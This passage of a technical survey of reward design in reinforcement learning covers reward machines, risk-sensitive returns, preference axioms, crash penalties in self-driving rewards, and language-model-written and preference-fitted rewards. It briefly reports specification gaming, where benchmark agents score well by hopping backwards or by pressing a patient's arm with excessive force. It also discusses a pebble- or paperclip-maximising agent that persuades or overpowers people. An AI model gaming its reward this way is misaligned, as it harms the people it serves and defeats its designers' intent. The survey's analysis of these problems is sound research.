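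The remedy is to add the total to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call it the stock and update it after each reward r by the rule

c' = (c + r)/γ.

Without discounting, this is plain addition. With discounting, dividing by γ puts past rewards in the units of the next one, so the agent can compare past and future rewards directly. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 9 counts as 10 one step later. In the undiscounted square-root example, a designer can reward each transition with √c' − √c. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total minus that of the initial one, so the agent is averse to risk although it maximises an ordinary expected sum. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes a fixed set of states. However, an agent with 1,000 states and 100 possible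 totals now has up to 100,000 states to learn about.

Ávila Pires and colleagues work out which goals their method can handle. The method tracks the whole distribution of returns, not only the average. The designer chooses a function f, and the agent maximises the expected value of f(x), where x is a starting stock plus the return. If the starting stock is minus 20, for example, x is the amount by which the return exceeds a target of 20.

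| Goal | f(x) | Where the method is guaranteed to work |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return | x | Finite tasks and endless discounted ones |
| Stay close to a target | −\|x\| | Finite tasks and endless discounted ones |
| Best average over the worst 5% of outcomes, with a suitably chosen starting stock | x if negative, otherwise 0 | Finite tasks and endless discounted ones |
| Smallest squared distance to a target | −x² | Finite tasks |
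| Highest chance of exceeding a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Finite tasks |

The last goal can fail in an endless task, as one of their examples shows. An agent can wait and get no reward, or press a button that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Its goal is a return above 0. Any policy that eventually presses the button is certain to succeed, so waiting one more step always looks as good as pressing now, and the agent may wait forever. A finite task has a deadline that prevents this.

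They also built a neural-network agent on these principles and tested it on small grid tasks and the video game Pong. By changing the starting stock, they could make a single trained agent aim for specific scores in Pong.

The running total doesn't help with every attitude to risk. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that values a high average return but subtracts a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely returns are spread. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. The second policy is better if the agent subtracts more than 2 times the variance, but following it requires remembering the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to temporal indifference and say that adding to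 the state overcomes it.

That recovers the best policy here, but a variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose the agent subtracts 3 times the variance. A guaranteed 1 then scores 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75, so the agent prefers the guaranteed 1. If we mix each option with a guaranteed 3 at even odds, the scores become −1 and about 0.19, and the preference reverses. Ávila Pires and colleagues require a property they call indifference to mixtures, which excludes preferences of this kind, and they prove that without it their method can fail to find the best policy.

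*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a 2022 paper, presents results on multiple objectives and risk as a disproof of Sutton's hypothesis. This seems too strong for risk aversion with a concave utility, because a designer who can choose the state can add the running total to it and keep a Markov reward. The objection is more serious for goals that violate independence, such as fairness on average or limits on averages. Choosing between two policies by coin toss always gives an expected return between those of the two policies, even if the reward depends on the entire history, so changing the state helps only if it also changes what counts as an outcome.

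### Is a single reward enough for intelligence?

These limits became part of a wider dispute about intelligence. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to find them again, and social skill to keep other squirrels from stealing them. Vamplew and colleagues accept reward maximisation as a basis for intelligence but object to limiting the reward to a single number.

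Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that linear weights miss some trade-offs and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. Both points are correct, but the theorem about nonlinear functions of the return doesn't refute what Silver and colleagues say about risk. In their framework, the environment produces the reward and may respond to the whole history, so it can keep the running total itself.

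They also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning as special cases of maximizing a single reward, and argue that a solution to the general problem also solves the special ones. Vamplew and colleagues argue the reverse, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, while compressing a longer list into one number loses information. They are right mathematically. But a list doesn't determine what to do when its entries conflict, so their agent needs a further rule for choosing. If that rule is a fixed weighting, the agent will choose as a single-reward agent would.

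The lost information matters most when priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained on a fixed combination of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel. If fuel becomes much more expensive, the car has to learn again with new weights. A car that learned about each factor separately, and prepared policies for many weightings, can switch policies immediately. This is a good reason to keep the rewards separate. However, a designer who foresees the change could instead put the price of fuel into the state and let a single reward depend on it.

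Their biological argument is weaker. They say that evolution may select for reproduction alone, but animals pursue food, water, safety and company as separate goals. The brain may weigh these goals on something like a common scale, but the weights shift with context, since food matters more to a hungry animal. A single reward function can express this shift if the state includes hunger. Vamplew and colleagues also conclude that one signal cannot combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. But a reward function can make pain count for more at each step than mild hunger does.

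Vamplew and colleagues concede that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and the emergence of language. They doubt that it accounts for the full range of human language and social life, where a speaker may want to persuade somebody without losing their trust. But an agent with one long-term goal might also protect that trust, because it will need the other person's cooperation later. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that an agent with a single reward could develop several internal ones, much as evolution produced animals with separate drives. They think designers would do better to build these in from the start, but acknowledge that such practical considerations are not an argument against the hypothesis.

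The sharpest disagreement concerns safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technologies or found a corporation. They offer this as evidence that a simple reward can produce general intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues think it resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. They conclude that even if one reward is enough for intelligence, it is not enough for intelligence that serves human interests. An agent with separate rewards for safety and production could report which one it sacrificed, and could defer to people when unsure of the right trade-off. Their example is a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against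 production.

These are reasons to prefer several rewards when building such a system, but they do not bear on the hypothesis about intelligence. Separate rewards also protect only what somebody thought to include. If none of the factory's rewards mentions animals, the system has no conflict to report when the parrot flies into the production line.

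## Whether value adds up step by step

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give a utility to each whole course of events, but a reward function assigns numbers to single transitions. Suppose a robot must fetch a cup and then go to the coffee machine. Arriving at the machine is worth something only if the robot has the cup. If the state records only the robot's position, arriving with the cup and arriving without it are the same transition, so they get the same reward.

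### The fifth axiom

Temporal indifference, the axiom that Bowling and colleagues add to the other four, excludes preferences of this kind. Let t be a transition and A an option, which can be a course of events or a gamble, and let t·A be the option A with t placed in front of it. The axiom requires that placing t in front of two options multiplies the difference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1:

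u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The number γ(t) may differ between transitions, but for a given t it must be the same whatever A and B are. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as a comparison of two gambles, where ~ means "exactly as good as":

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

At γ(t) = 1, all the probabilities are one half. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the parcel robot makes a quick delivery or a slow one, and in one of the two cases the robot must first walk an extra step. The designer must not care which delivery the extra step delays, however much better the quick one is. At γ(t) = 0.9, the delayed delivery has a probability of about 0.53 in both gambles, which makes up for the way discounting shrinks the difference in value between the two deliveries when they are delayed.

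Bowling and colleagues prove that a designer's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h, with a utility of 0 for the empty history. Most of the proof is a substitution. If B is the empty history, the first equation becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), and r(t) is simply another name for u(t). In the other direction, if the formula holds, then subtracting it for one history from the same formula for another cancels r(t) and leaves the axiom. Applying the formula repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is a return whose discount can vary from step to step.

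They also give an algorithm for finding these numbers. The designer compares the empty history, each transition on its own, and each transition twice in a row, using break-even gambles to place them on one scale. If charging the battery once is worth 5 and charging it twice is worth 9.5, then 5 + 5γ = 9.5, so the discount for charging is 0.9. This works only if the transition's own reward is not zero. For 40 transitions, the designer has to place 81 short histories, however long the robot's actual runs are.

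The axiom allows the past to shrink the difference between two futures, but not to reverse it or create one. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate this with an agent that reaches a middle state by one of two routes and then chooses between two endings. The original four axioms allow a designer to prefer one ending after the first route and the other after the second, so the agent has to remember which route it took. Their own axiom, memorylessness, forbids this by requiring that adding the same past to two futures never changes their ranking. It leads to the same formula, except that the multiplier can be any positive number, including one above 1. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1 and gives a plain sum of rewards.

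The coffee robot designer's preferences violate both temporal indifference and memorylessness. Without a cup, going to the coffee machine is no better than standing still, so the difference in value between them is zero. After the robot has picked up a cup, the difference is positive, so it cannot be a multiple of the earlier difference.

### Acting differently in two states

The robot that had to heat exactly one of two rooms faced a similar obstacle. Abel and colleagues study the general version of this task. There are two states and two actions, a and b, and the agent must take a different action in each state. The acceptable policies are "a then b" and "b then a", and the unacceptable ones are "a in both" and "b in both".

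Suppose first that the actions don't affect how often the agent visits each state. Let d₁ and d₂ be the discounted numbers of visits. A policy that takes action x in the first state and y in the second has the value

V(x, y) = d₁R(1, x) + d₂R(2, y)

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives the same four terms as adding those of the two unacceptable ones:

V(a, b) + V(b, a) = V(a, a) + V(b, b)

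As with the heaters, no reward function can therefore put both acceptable policies on top.

Abel and colleagues prove that the task remains impossible for every choice of transition probabilities and discount factor. This follows from the standard result that if a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state produces a policy that is at least as good. Changing one action in an acceptable policy always makes it unacceptable, so if an acceptable policy were not optimal, some unacceptable policy would be at least as good. If both acceptable policies were optimal, both actions would be optimal in both states, and all four policies would tie.

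The same thing happens with more natural instructions. Suppose the state is the agent's position in a grid and the instruction is "always move in the same direction", with all four directions acceptable. No Markov reward can make those four policies better than all the others. Sometimes it helps to let the acceptable policies differ in value. If every policy except "b in both" is acceptable, the equation above shows that the three acceptable policies can't have equal values unless the fourth has the same value. But giving b a lower reward than a in each state makes all three better than the fourth.

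Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state problem to temporal indifference. After a in the first state, b is the better continuation, and after b in the first state, a is better. A transition can't reverse a difference, so b would have to be both better and worse than a when considered on its own. (Their explanation uses only the first of these comparisons, but the contradiction needs both.)

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample, the one with the unreachable state, violates none of the five axioms but conflicts with how Bowling and colleagues derive preferences between policies from preferences between histories. They assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, its gamble over the histories so far is always at least as good as the other's. This assumption also lets their theorem cover tasks that never end, including those where only the average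 reward per step matters, because the total reward of a policy with a higher average eventually becomes higher and stays higher.

### Finding a reward or proving there is none

For a known, finite environment, a designer can check whether a task of this kind has a reward function. Abel and colleagues reduce this check to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The environment and a policy determine how often the agent is expected to make each transition, with later transitions discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each transition's unknown reward multiplied by its discounted frequency, so requiring one policy to be better than another gives a linear inequality in the rewards.

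The program maximizes ε while requiring all acceptable policies to have the same value, which must be at least ε higher than the value of any unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in exactly one state. If the largest possible ε is above zero, the solution is a suitable reward function, and otherwise none exists.

Checking only the neighbours is enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. The last unacceptable policy in that sequence is a neighbour of an acceptable one, and it is at least as good as the policy that started the sequence. Far fewer policies therefore need checking. With four states and three actions, there are 81 non-random policies, but two acceptable ones have at most 16 neighbours between them.

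The same method works for rankings of policies or of courses of events. It also works for several environments at once, with all their inequalities in one program. The method requires that rewards can be any real numbers. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward function fits a given list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

Abel and colleagues used the program to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and γ = 0.95, and each task had two acceptable policies. They varied six features one at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the environment, and how much the acceptable policies differed. They drew 200 random tasks for each data point.

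In nearly all settings, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function. Dropping the requirement that acceptable policies tie made more tasks expressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other, as the two-state example suggests. The tasks were random sets of policies rather than a sample of what designers want, so these results don't show how often a real project will run into the problem.

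In another experiment, an agent learned to cross the textbook grid with the goal square and the fire. It moved as intended 65% of the time and otherwise slipped to one side. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire aimed in a direction from which it could not slip into the flames, and relied on slips to make progress. Abel and colleagues trained agents on a reward function from their program and on an ordinary one that gave +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. Each agent had 250 episodes of 10 steps, and they repeated the experiment 50 times.

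The agents with the designed rewards quickly learned an acceptable policy, while those with the ordinary rewards ended slightly short of a perfect match. The speed is unsurprising, since the program that designed the rewards was given the acceptable policies as input. The result for the ordinary rewards is more useful, because they look like a fair statement of "reach the goal and avoid the fire" but favoured somewhat different behaviour.

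### Discounting as part of the goal

In the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, both the reward and the discount γ(t) come from the designer's preferences. A constant discount gives the ordinary return, and a discount of 0 ends an episode because nothing after that transition affects the total. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with the 2019 argument that one fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational. Pitis added three axioms to the original four and derived a discount that depends on the state and the action.

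This could matter when transitions take different lengths of time. Suppose an office robot's designer discounts by 0.1% per second. A one-second step needs a discount factor of 0.999, but a one-minute lift ride needs one of about 0.94. A single γ for both would discount the ride only as much as the step. The designer could instead split the ride into 60 transitions, but this would require a larger set of states.

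Letting the discount vary doesn't help when one robot serves two objectives with different time preferences. Suppose a household robot can improve comfort, which its owner discounts by 10% a day, or make repairs, which the owner discounts by 1% a day. After some number of identical days, it must choose between a job worth 10 points of comfort and one worth 8 points of repair.

| Days before the choice | Comfort job | Repair job |
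|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 7.92 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 7.84 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 7.76 |

The comfort job is better on its own, but the repair job is better when the same three days precede both. This reversal violates temporal indifference, so no reward and discount on each transition can reproduce the owner's preferences, even though each objective would be easy to express separately. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Pitis and two co-authors for a proof that some problems with several objectives cannot be reduced to a scalar one. One simple case is when the objectives have different time preferences.

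A robot that ignores the date will also change its plan. Three days in advance it plans to do the repair, but on the day it does the comfort job. Bowling and colleagues mention a familiar human example, in which someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but after 100 days would rather take the $100 at once. The designer can hold the robot to the owner's original ranking by including the number of days in the state. The reward on day n is then 0.9ⁿ times the comfort plus 0.99ⁿ times the repairs, with no further discounting.

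### Goals about what remains possible

Some goals depend on what could happen, even if it never does. If a robot must always be able to return to the start, it can meet that requirement without ever returning. Skalse and Abate call tasks like this modal, after the philosophical distinction between what is the case and what could be. For example, the claim that nothing can travel faster than light is stronger than the claim that nothing does.

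Their modal reward functions take the environment's transition probabilities as an extra input. For example, an agent might receive 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't get back to the start. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies the same way as a given modal one. No single ordinary reward function does this in every environment unless the modal goal is "vacuous", which they define to mean that such a reward function exists. This second half of the theorem is therefore true by definition, and its importance depends on whether the goals people care about are vacuous.

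No single ordinary reward function can express the goal of being able to go back in every environment. Suppose two buildings are identical except that the storeroom door opens from both sides in the first and locks behind the robot in the second. A robot that enters the storeroom and stays there makes the same transitions in both buildings, so any ordinary reward function gives it the same return in both. The same is true of a robot that stays in the corridor. But a designer who cares only about the robot being able to go back considers the two policies equally good in the first building and prefers the corridor in the second.

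This difficulty differs from the one with the cup. Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences between histories, without reference to the environment. Here the histories are identical, so remembering more of the past wouldn't help. The state would have to include whether the robot can get back from where it is, which is a fact about the building.

Skalse and Abate argue that supplying such facts requires knowing the environment in detail and laboriously listing states, which defeats the purpose of learning in an unknown environment. With an accurate map, a simple search could produce the list, so the objection is weaker for a known building than for one where the robot has to discover which doors lock.

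Skalse and Abate also explain why a designer might want a modal goal. A robot trained in a simulator could learn to work right beside an unsafe state because it never slips in simulation. Telling it to avoid states from which it could quickly enter an unsafe one leaves a margin for errors in the simulator. They cite existing methods for limiting side effects as algorithms that already pursue some goals of this type.

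### The cup and then the coffee

When the worth of a step depends on the past, the designer can add the relevant history to the state, as with the running total for a risk-averse agent. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer's preferences depend on a richer stream of observations than the agent's own. The axiom then has to hold only for transitions that include the extra information. In the heated rooms, for example, the designer only needs to add the robot's last action to the state and give a reward of 1 whenever the next action differs.

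A reward machine adds such memory systematically. It has a finite number of memory states, rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward for each move. For the coffee robot, three memory states are enough.

| Memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cup | Robot reaches the cupboard | Cup | 0 |
| No cup | Robot reaches the coffee machine | No cup | 0 |
| Cup | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Finished | 1 |

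All other events leave the memory unchanged and give a reward of 0. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with the cupboard one step to the left and the coffee machine one step to the right. It should go left to get the cup, then right to the coffee machine, so the correct action in the middle depends on whether it has the cup.

At γ = 0.9, this plan has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. Going to the coffee machine first wastes two steps and lowers the return to about 0.66. A robot that knows only its position can't follow the plan. If it always turns left in the middle, it never gets coffee, and if it always turns right, it never gets a cup. The best it can do is toss a fair coin each time it reaches the middle, which gives an expected return of about 0.57.

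Once the state is the pair of position and memory, the reward is Markov again and ordinary learning algorithms apply. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives a longer example, in which an agent must find equipment, then ore, then a market, while avoiding traps. It also describes a learning method that uses the reward machine's known rules to update the agent's estimates for every memory state after each step. When the coffee robot reaches the coffee machine without a cup, for example, it can still work out what that step would have earned with one.

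Corazza and colleagues extend reward machines to random rewards. An ordinary reward machine can output only a fixed number for each transition, so it can't represent a reward that varies, such as the price of ore in their example. When an agent tries to infer such a machine from noisy experience, either no machine fits the data exactly, or the inferred one grows very large because it encodes the noise as part of the rules. Their version, first presented in 2022, attaches a probability distribution over rewards to each transition. Two such machines lead to the same best policy if their average rewards agree after every sequence of events, so the agent has to infer only the averages. The method needs a known bound on the noise, and the noise must be small enough that different rewards can be told apart.

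### What a finite machine cannot count

Suppose the robot must collect any number of cups and then pour exactly that many coffees. A designer can build a reward machine for three cups, or for three hundred, but not one that works for every number. A machine with 50 memory states must be in the same state after two different numbers of cups between 0 and 50, and from then on it can't distinguish them. In computer science terms, reward machines can recognise only regular languages, the patterns that a finite memory can check.

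Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, remove this limit by letting the rules store variables. Their rule for the cup problem would add 1 to a stored number for each cup and subtract 1 for each coffee. They tested the approach on a grid of letters, where square A showed a number N from 1 to 10. The agent then had to visit B, then C, and then D exactly N times.

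Donnelly and colleagues' method learned the task for every N they tested. The comparison method, counting reward automata, has counters but failed for N above 3 because Donnelly and colleagues had defined its possible inputs only up to 3, a limit they describe as arbitrary. For smaller N, one version of the comparison method learned faster than theirs and another learned more slowly. Counting automata with two counters can in principle carry out any computation, so the advantage of stored variables here is convenience. For the instruction "go to C if you saw A fewer than M times, otherwise to D", both older methods need about M branches, while the new rules stay the same length whatever M is.

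Another of their experiments shows why the agent must be able to see the memory. With N fixed at 1, agents that received the memory as part of their state learned the task within 1,000 episodes. Agents trained on an earlier system that hid the memory did not learn reliably. The same move to C sometimes earned them a reward and sometimes a penalty, and nothing in their state distinguished the two cases.

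Stored variables can make the number of memory states infinite, in which case the usual guarantees for learning with a table of values no longer hold. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by limiting N. They also mention related extensions that add a stack or numerical quantities to reward machines.

### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

Another option is to state the goal as a logical formula. Linear temporal logic combines statements about transitions with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The coffee task becomes "eventually reach the cupboard, and after that eventually reach the coffee machine". The formula is either true or false for each course of events, and the agent maximises the probability that it is true. This logic has no operator for what could have happened, so it can't express the goal of being able to return. According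 to Skalse and Abate, a related logic called computation tree logic can express many such goals.

Subramani and colleagues compared the expressiveness of 17 ways of specifying objectives, covering all 289 ordered pairs. One way is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. The table gives some of the limits they found.

| Specification | How it scores a policy | Something it cannot express |
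|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected return, with memory | A sudden jump in score after a tiny change in the policy |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | A strict ranking of three non-random policies in an environment without chance |
| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step, forever | A preference about the early steps alone |
| Any function of the course of events | Its expected value | Reaching a 50% chance of some event, with no credit for more |
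| Any function from policies to numbers | The number itself | Some lexicographic orderings |

A small change in policy can cause a sudden jump in the probability of success when the goal is "never press the button" and the task goes on forever. A policy that never presses the button succeeds with certainty. A policy that presses it with probability one in a million at each step will almost surely press it eventually, so its probability of success is zero. The discounted return differs only slightly between the two policies, even with a finite memory added.

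Reward machines can express everything that ordinary Markov rewards can, but many of the other methods cannot be ranked this way. Subramani and colleagues list five that can each express something the other four cannot: reward machines, linear temporal logic, long-run averages, a nonlinear function of the expected return, and rewards with an added term for how the policy spreads probability over actions. They advise designers to choose according to the task.

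The most expressive methods are probably impractical. For example, an arbitrary function of the ordinary return is as expressive as an arbitrary function of the whole course of events, but the proof chooses rewards so that every course of events has a different return, which can then be used to identify everything that happened. Another of their equivalences needs a separate reward function for every possible transition. They did not assess how hard each type of objective is to optimise, but they suspect that none of the most expressive methods can be optimised efficiently in general.

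They also compare only policies that choose actions from the environment's current state, as many common algorithms do. This matters most for objectives that involve memory. In the coffee corridor, if the state is the robot's position, they leave out the policy that goes left without the cup and right with it, and the best remaining policy is the coin toss.

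## Where the numbers come from

Even when a reward function could express a goal exactly, someone still has to find the right numbers. Designers set them by hand, have a language model write them, or fit them to people's choices between pairs of results. In each case, one can work out what the numbers imply and ask whether anyone would agree to it.

### The price of a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time steps and stopping conditions, so they often wrote to the papers' authors. For nine of the ten, they estimated the undiscounted return of three drives: one where the car arrives safely, one where it crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked.

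Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than crash it, but seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash higher. (One of the seven was for a racing game.) These are the estimates for five of the nine:

| Task | Arrives | Crashes halfway | Stays parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, a simulated town | 1,003 | 501 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 1,225 | 601.5 | −50 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 549.6 | 174.8 | −3,711 |
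| Crossing an intersection | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through a crowd | −31 | −2,342 | −120 |

The CARLA reward function adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car is entirely in the wrong lane, but only 0.00002 for a collision that does the greatest possible damage. A car that swerves fully into the wrong lane and crashes at 60 km/h after 500 metres therefore ends with about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501. Discounting, which most of the papers used in training, would not correct this, because it makes later penalties smaller. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, the penalty for a crash 30 seconds ahead shrinks to about 5% of its value.

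For the two reward functions that rank the crash below parking, Knox and colleagues calculated a break-even point. At the intersection, a car that arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes is worth as much as a parked one when 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1. This gives p = 0.835, or about five safe crossings per crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car should drive if it covers more than 0.11 km per crash. For LeTS-Drive, the figure is 1.02 km. (The published appendix lists a crash return of −516 for LeTS-Drive, which leaves out the effect of speed, but the 1.02 km includes it.)

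By one rough estimate, a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels about 2,000 times as far per crash as LeTS-Drive's reward function requires. The comparison is a little unfair because crowds and intersections are riskier than ordinary roads, but that can hardly explain a factor of 2,000.

A designer can also work backwards from the distance a car should cover per crash to the crash penalty. If the car earns 1 point per metre and nothing for staying parked, the penalty has to be roughly that distance in metres. For 100,000 km per crash, the CARLA reward function would need a penalty of about 100 million.

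A practical argument for small crash penalties is that a car crashes constantly while it is still learning. If the penalty for each crash is very large, the car may learn never to move, because driving really does score worse. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. The low early penalty is then part of the training method, and the goal still weighs crashes correctly against other outcomes.

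They also suggest expressing everything in money, since governments have already priced some of the harms. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. But a common unit doesn't determine what to measure. If the reward is proportional to progress along the route, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

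### Designing by trial and error

All eight teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They chose some weights, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people do this. The participants, mostly PhD students, came from four US research universities, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning.

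Participants had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it has to drink to recover. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

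A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses this goal exactly, and the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added something else, such as a reward for not being thirsty. In the end, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least one arrangement of food and water.

One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, reasoning that this was best, then 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking sounds sensible. An agent at the water earns 0.3 on every step without thirst. If the food is nine steps away, the chance of arriving before becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and after a failed trip the agent gets −1 on each step back. Most participants (83%) talked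 about rewards in this way, as ratings of how good each state is. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Trial and error also favors numbers that suit one learning algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easiest arrangements. Fifteen of them had earlier tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did the task. The rankings at discount factors of γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 correlated at only 0.07. So when an agent does badly, its designer can't easily tell whether the reward function encodes the wrong goal or suits the algorithm poorly. The study covers only one small task, but more complicated tasks have more numbers to get wrong.

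Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the proposal in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). The paper suggested that an agent should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. The agent should then act cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

Another remedy is to check the numbers before training. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for how well a reward function agrees with an expert's choices between pairs of results. Without ties, the score is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so 12 correct pairs out of 15 give 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In a study with 11 practitioners, the score helped them choose between finished reward functions.

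In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues then gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone could watch 15 pairs of landings, see which landing in each pair an expert preferred, and check the returns of both under the current weights. Six participants also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six participants' final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' weights. Both figures are very uncertain with so few people, but the difference is striking because the score only summarised information that everyone had. Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average.

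### Rewards written by language models

Language models can take over much of this work. In the usual procedure, a model reads a description of the task and writes several candidate reward functions as code. The system trains an agent on each candidate, keeps the one whose agent did best, and prompts the model to improve it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on four collections of simulated robot tasks. In one run on a button-pressing task for a robot arm, agents trained on eight candidates from the same model had success rates between 0% and 89%. Most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly changed the weights.

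Most of these methods judge which agent did best by the benchmark's own score, which is often a reward function that a person wrote. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated how natural they looked. On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripted robots did about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. On another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

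The scripted robots got their scores without a language model, so the problem here lies in the benchmark's numbers. Better automatic search would probably make the problem worse, because it would find high-scoring behaviour faster while still selecting for the same score.

*medR* (2026) found a similar imbalance when language models wrote reward functions for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. GPT-5's reward function scored 0.73 on the paper's survival measure but only 0.50 on its competence measure, which suggests that the trained policy used inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

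### Fitting rewards to comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two results than to give either one a number. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into rewards. It assumes that each result has a reward r and that

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal rewards give a 50% probability of choosing A over B, a difference of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds of two to one correspond to a difference of 0.69. When A and B are sequences of transitions, r is the sum of the rewards on each sequence's transitions. The fitting procedure searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Developers of language models use this method to train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses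 with high scores.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula:

- Preferences are transitive.
- A single number for each response determines them.
- The probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two numbers.
- Choices are independent of one another, and it doesn't matter who the rater is.

The third assumption requires more than transitive preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the model fits exactly only if each response has a positive number h such that the odds of A over B are h(A)/h(B). If the odds are two to one for A over B and for B over C, they must be four to one for A over C. If they were three to one, the preferences would still be transitive, but the model would not fit them exactly.

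The formula also determines what the size of a reward means. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the formula follows if people perceive the difference in quality between two options with random errors that have a logistic distribution, with the same spread for every pair. That spread sets the unit of reward, so the fitted rewards measure how reliably people choose one option over the other, which may have little to do with how much they care about the difference.

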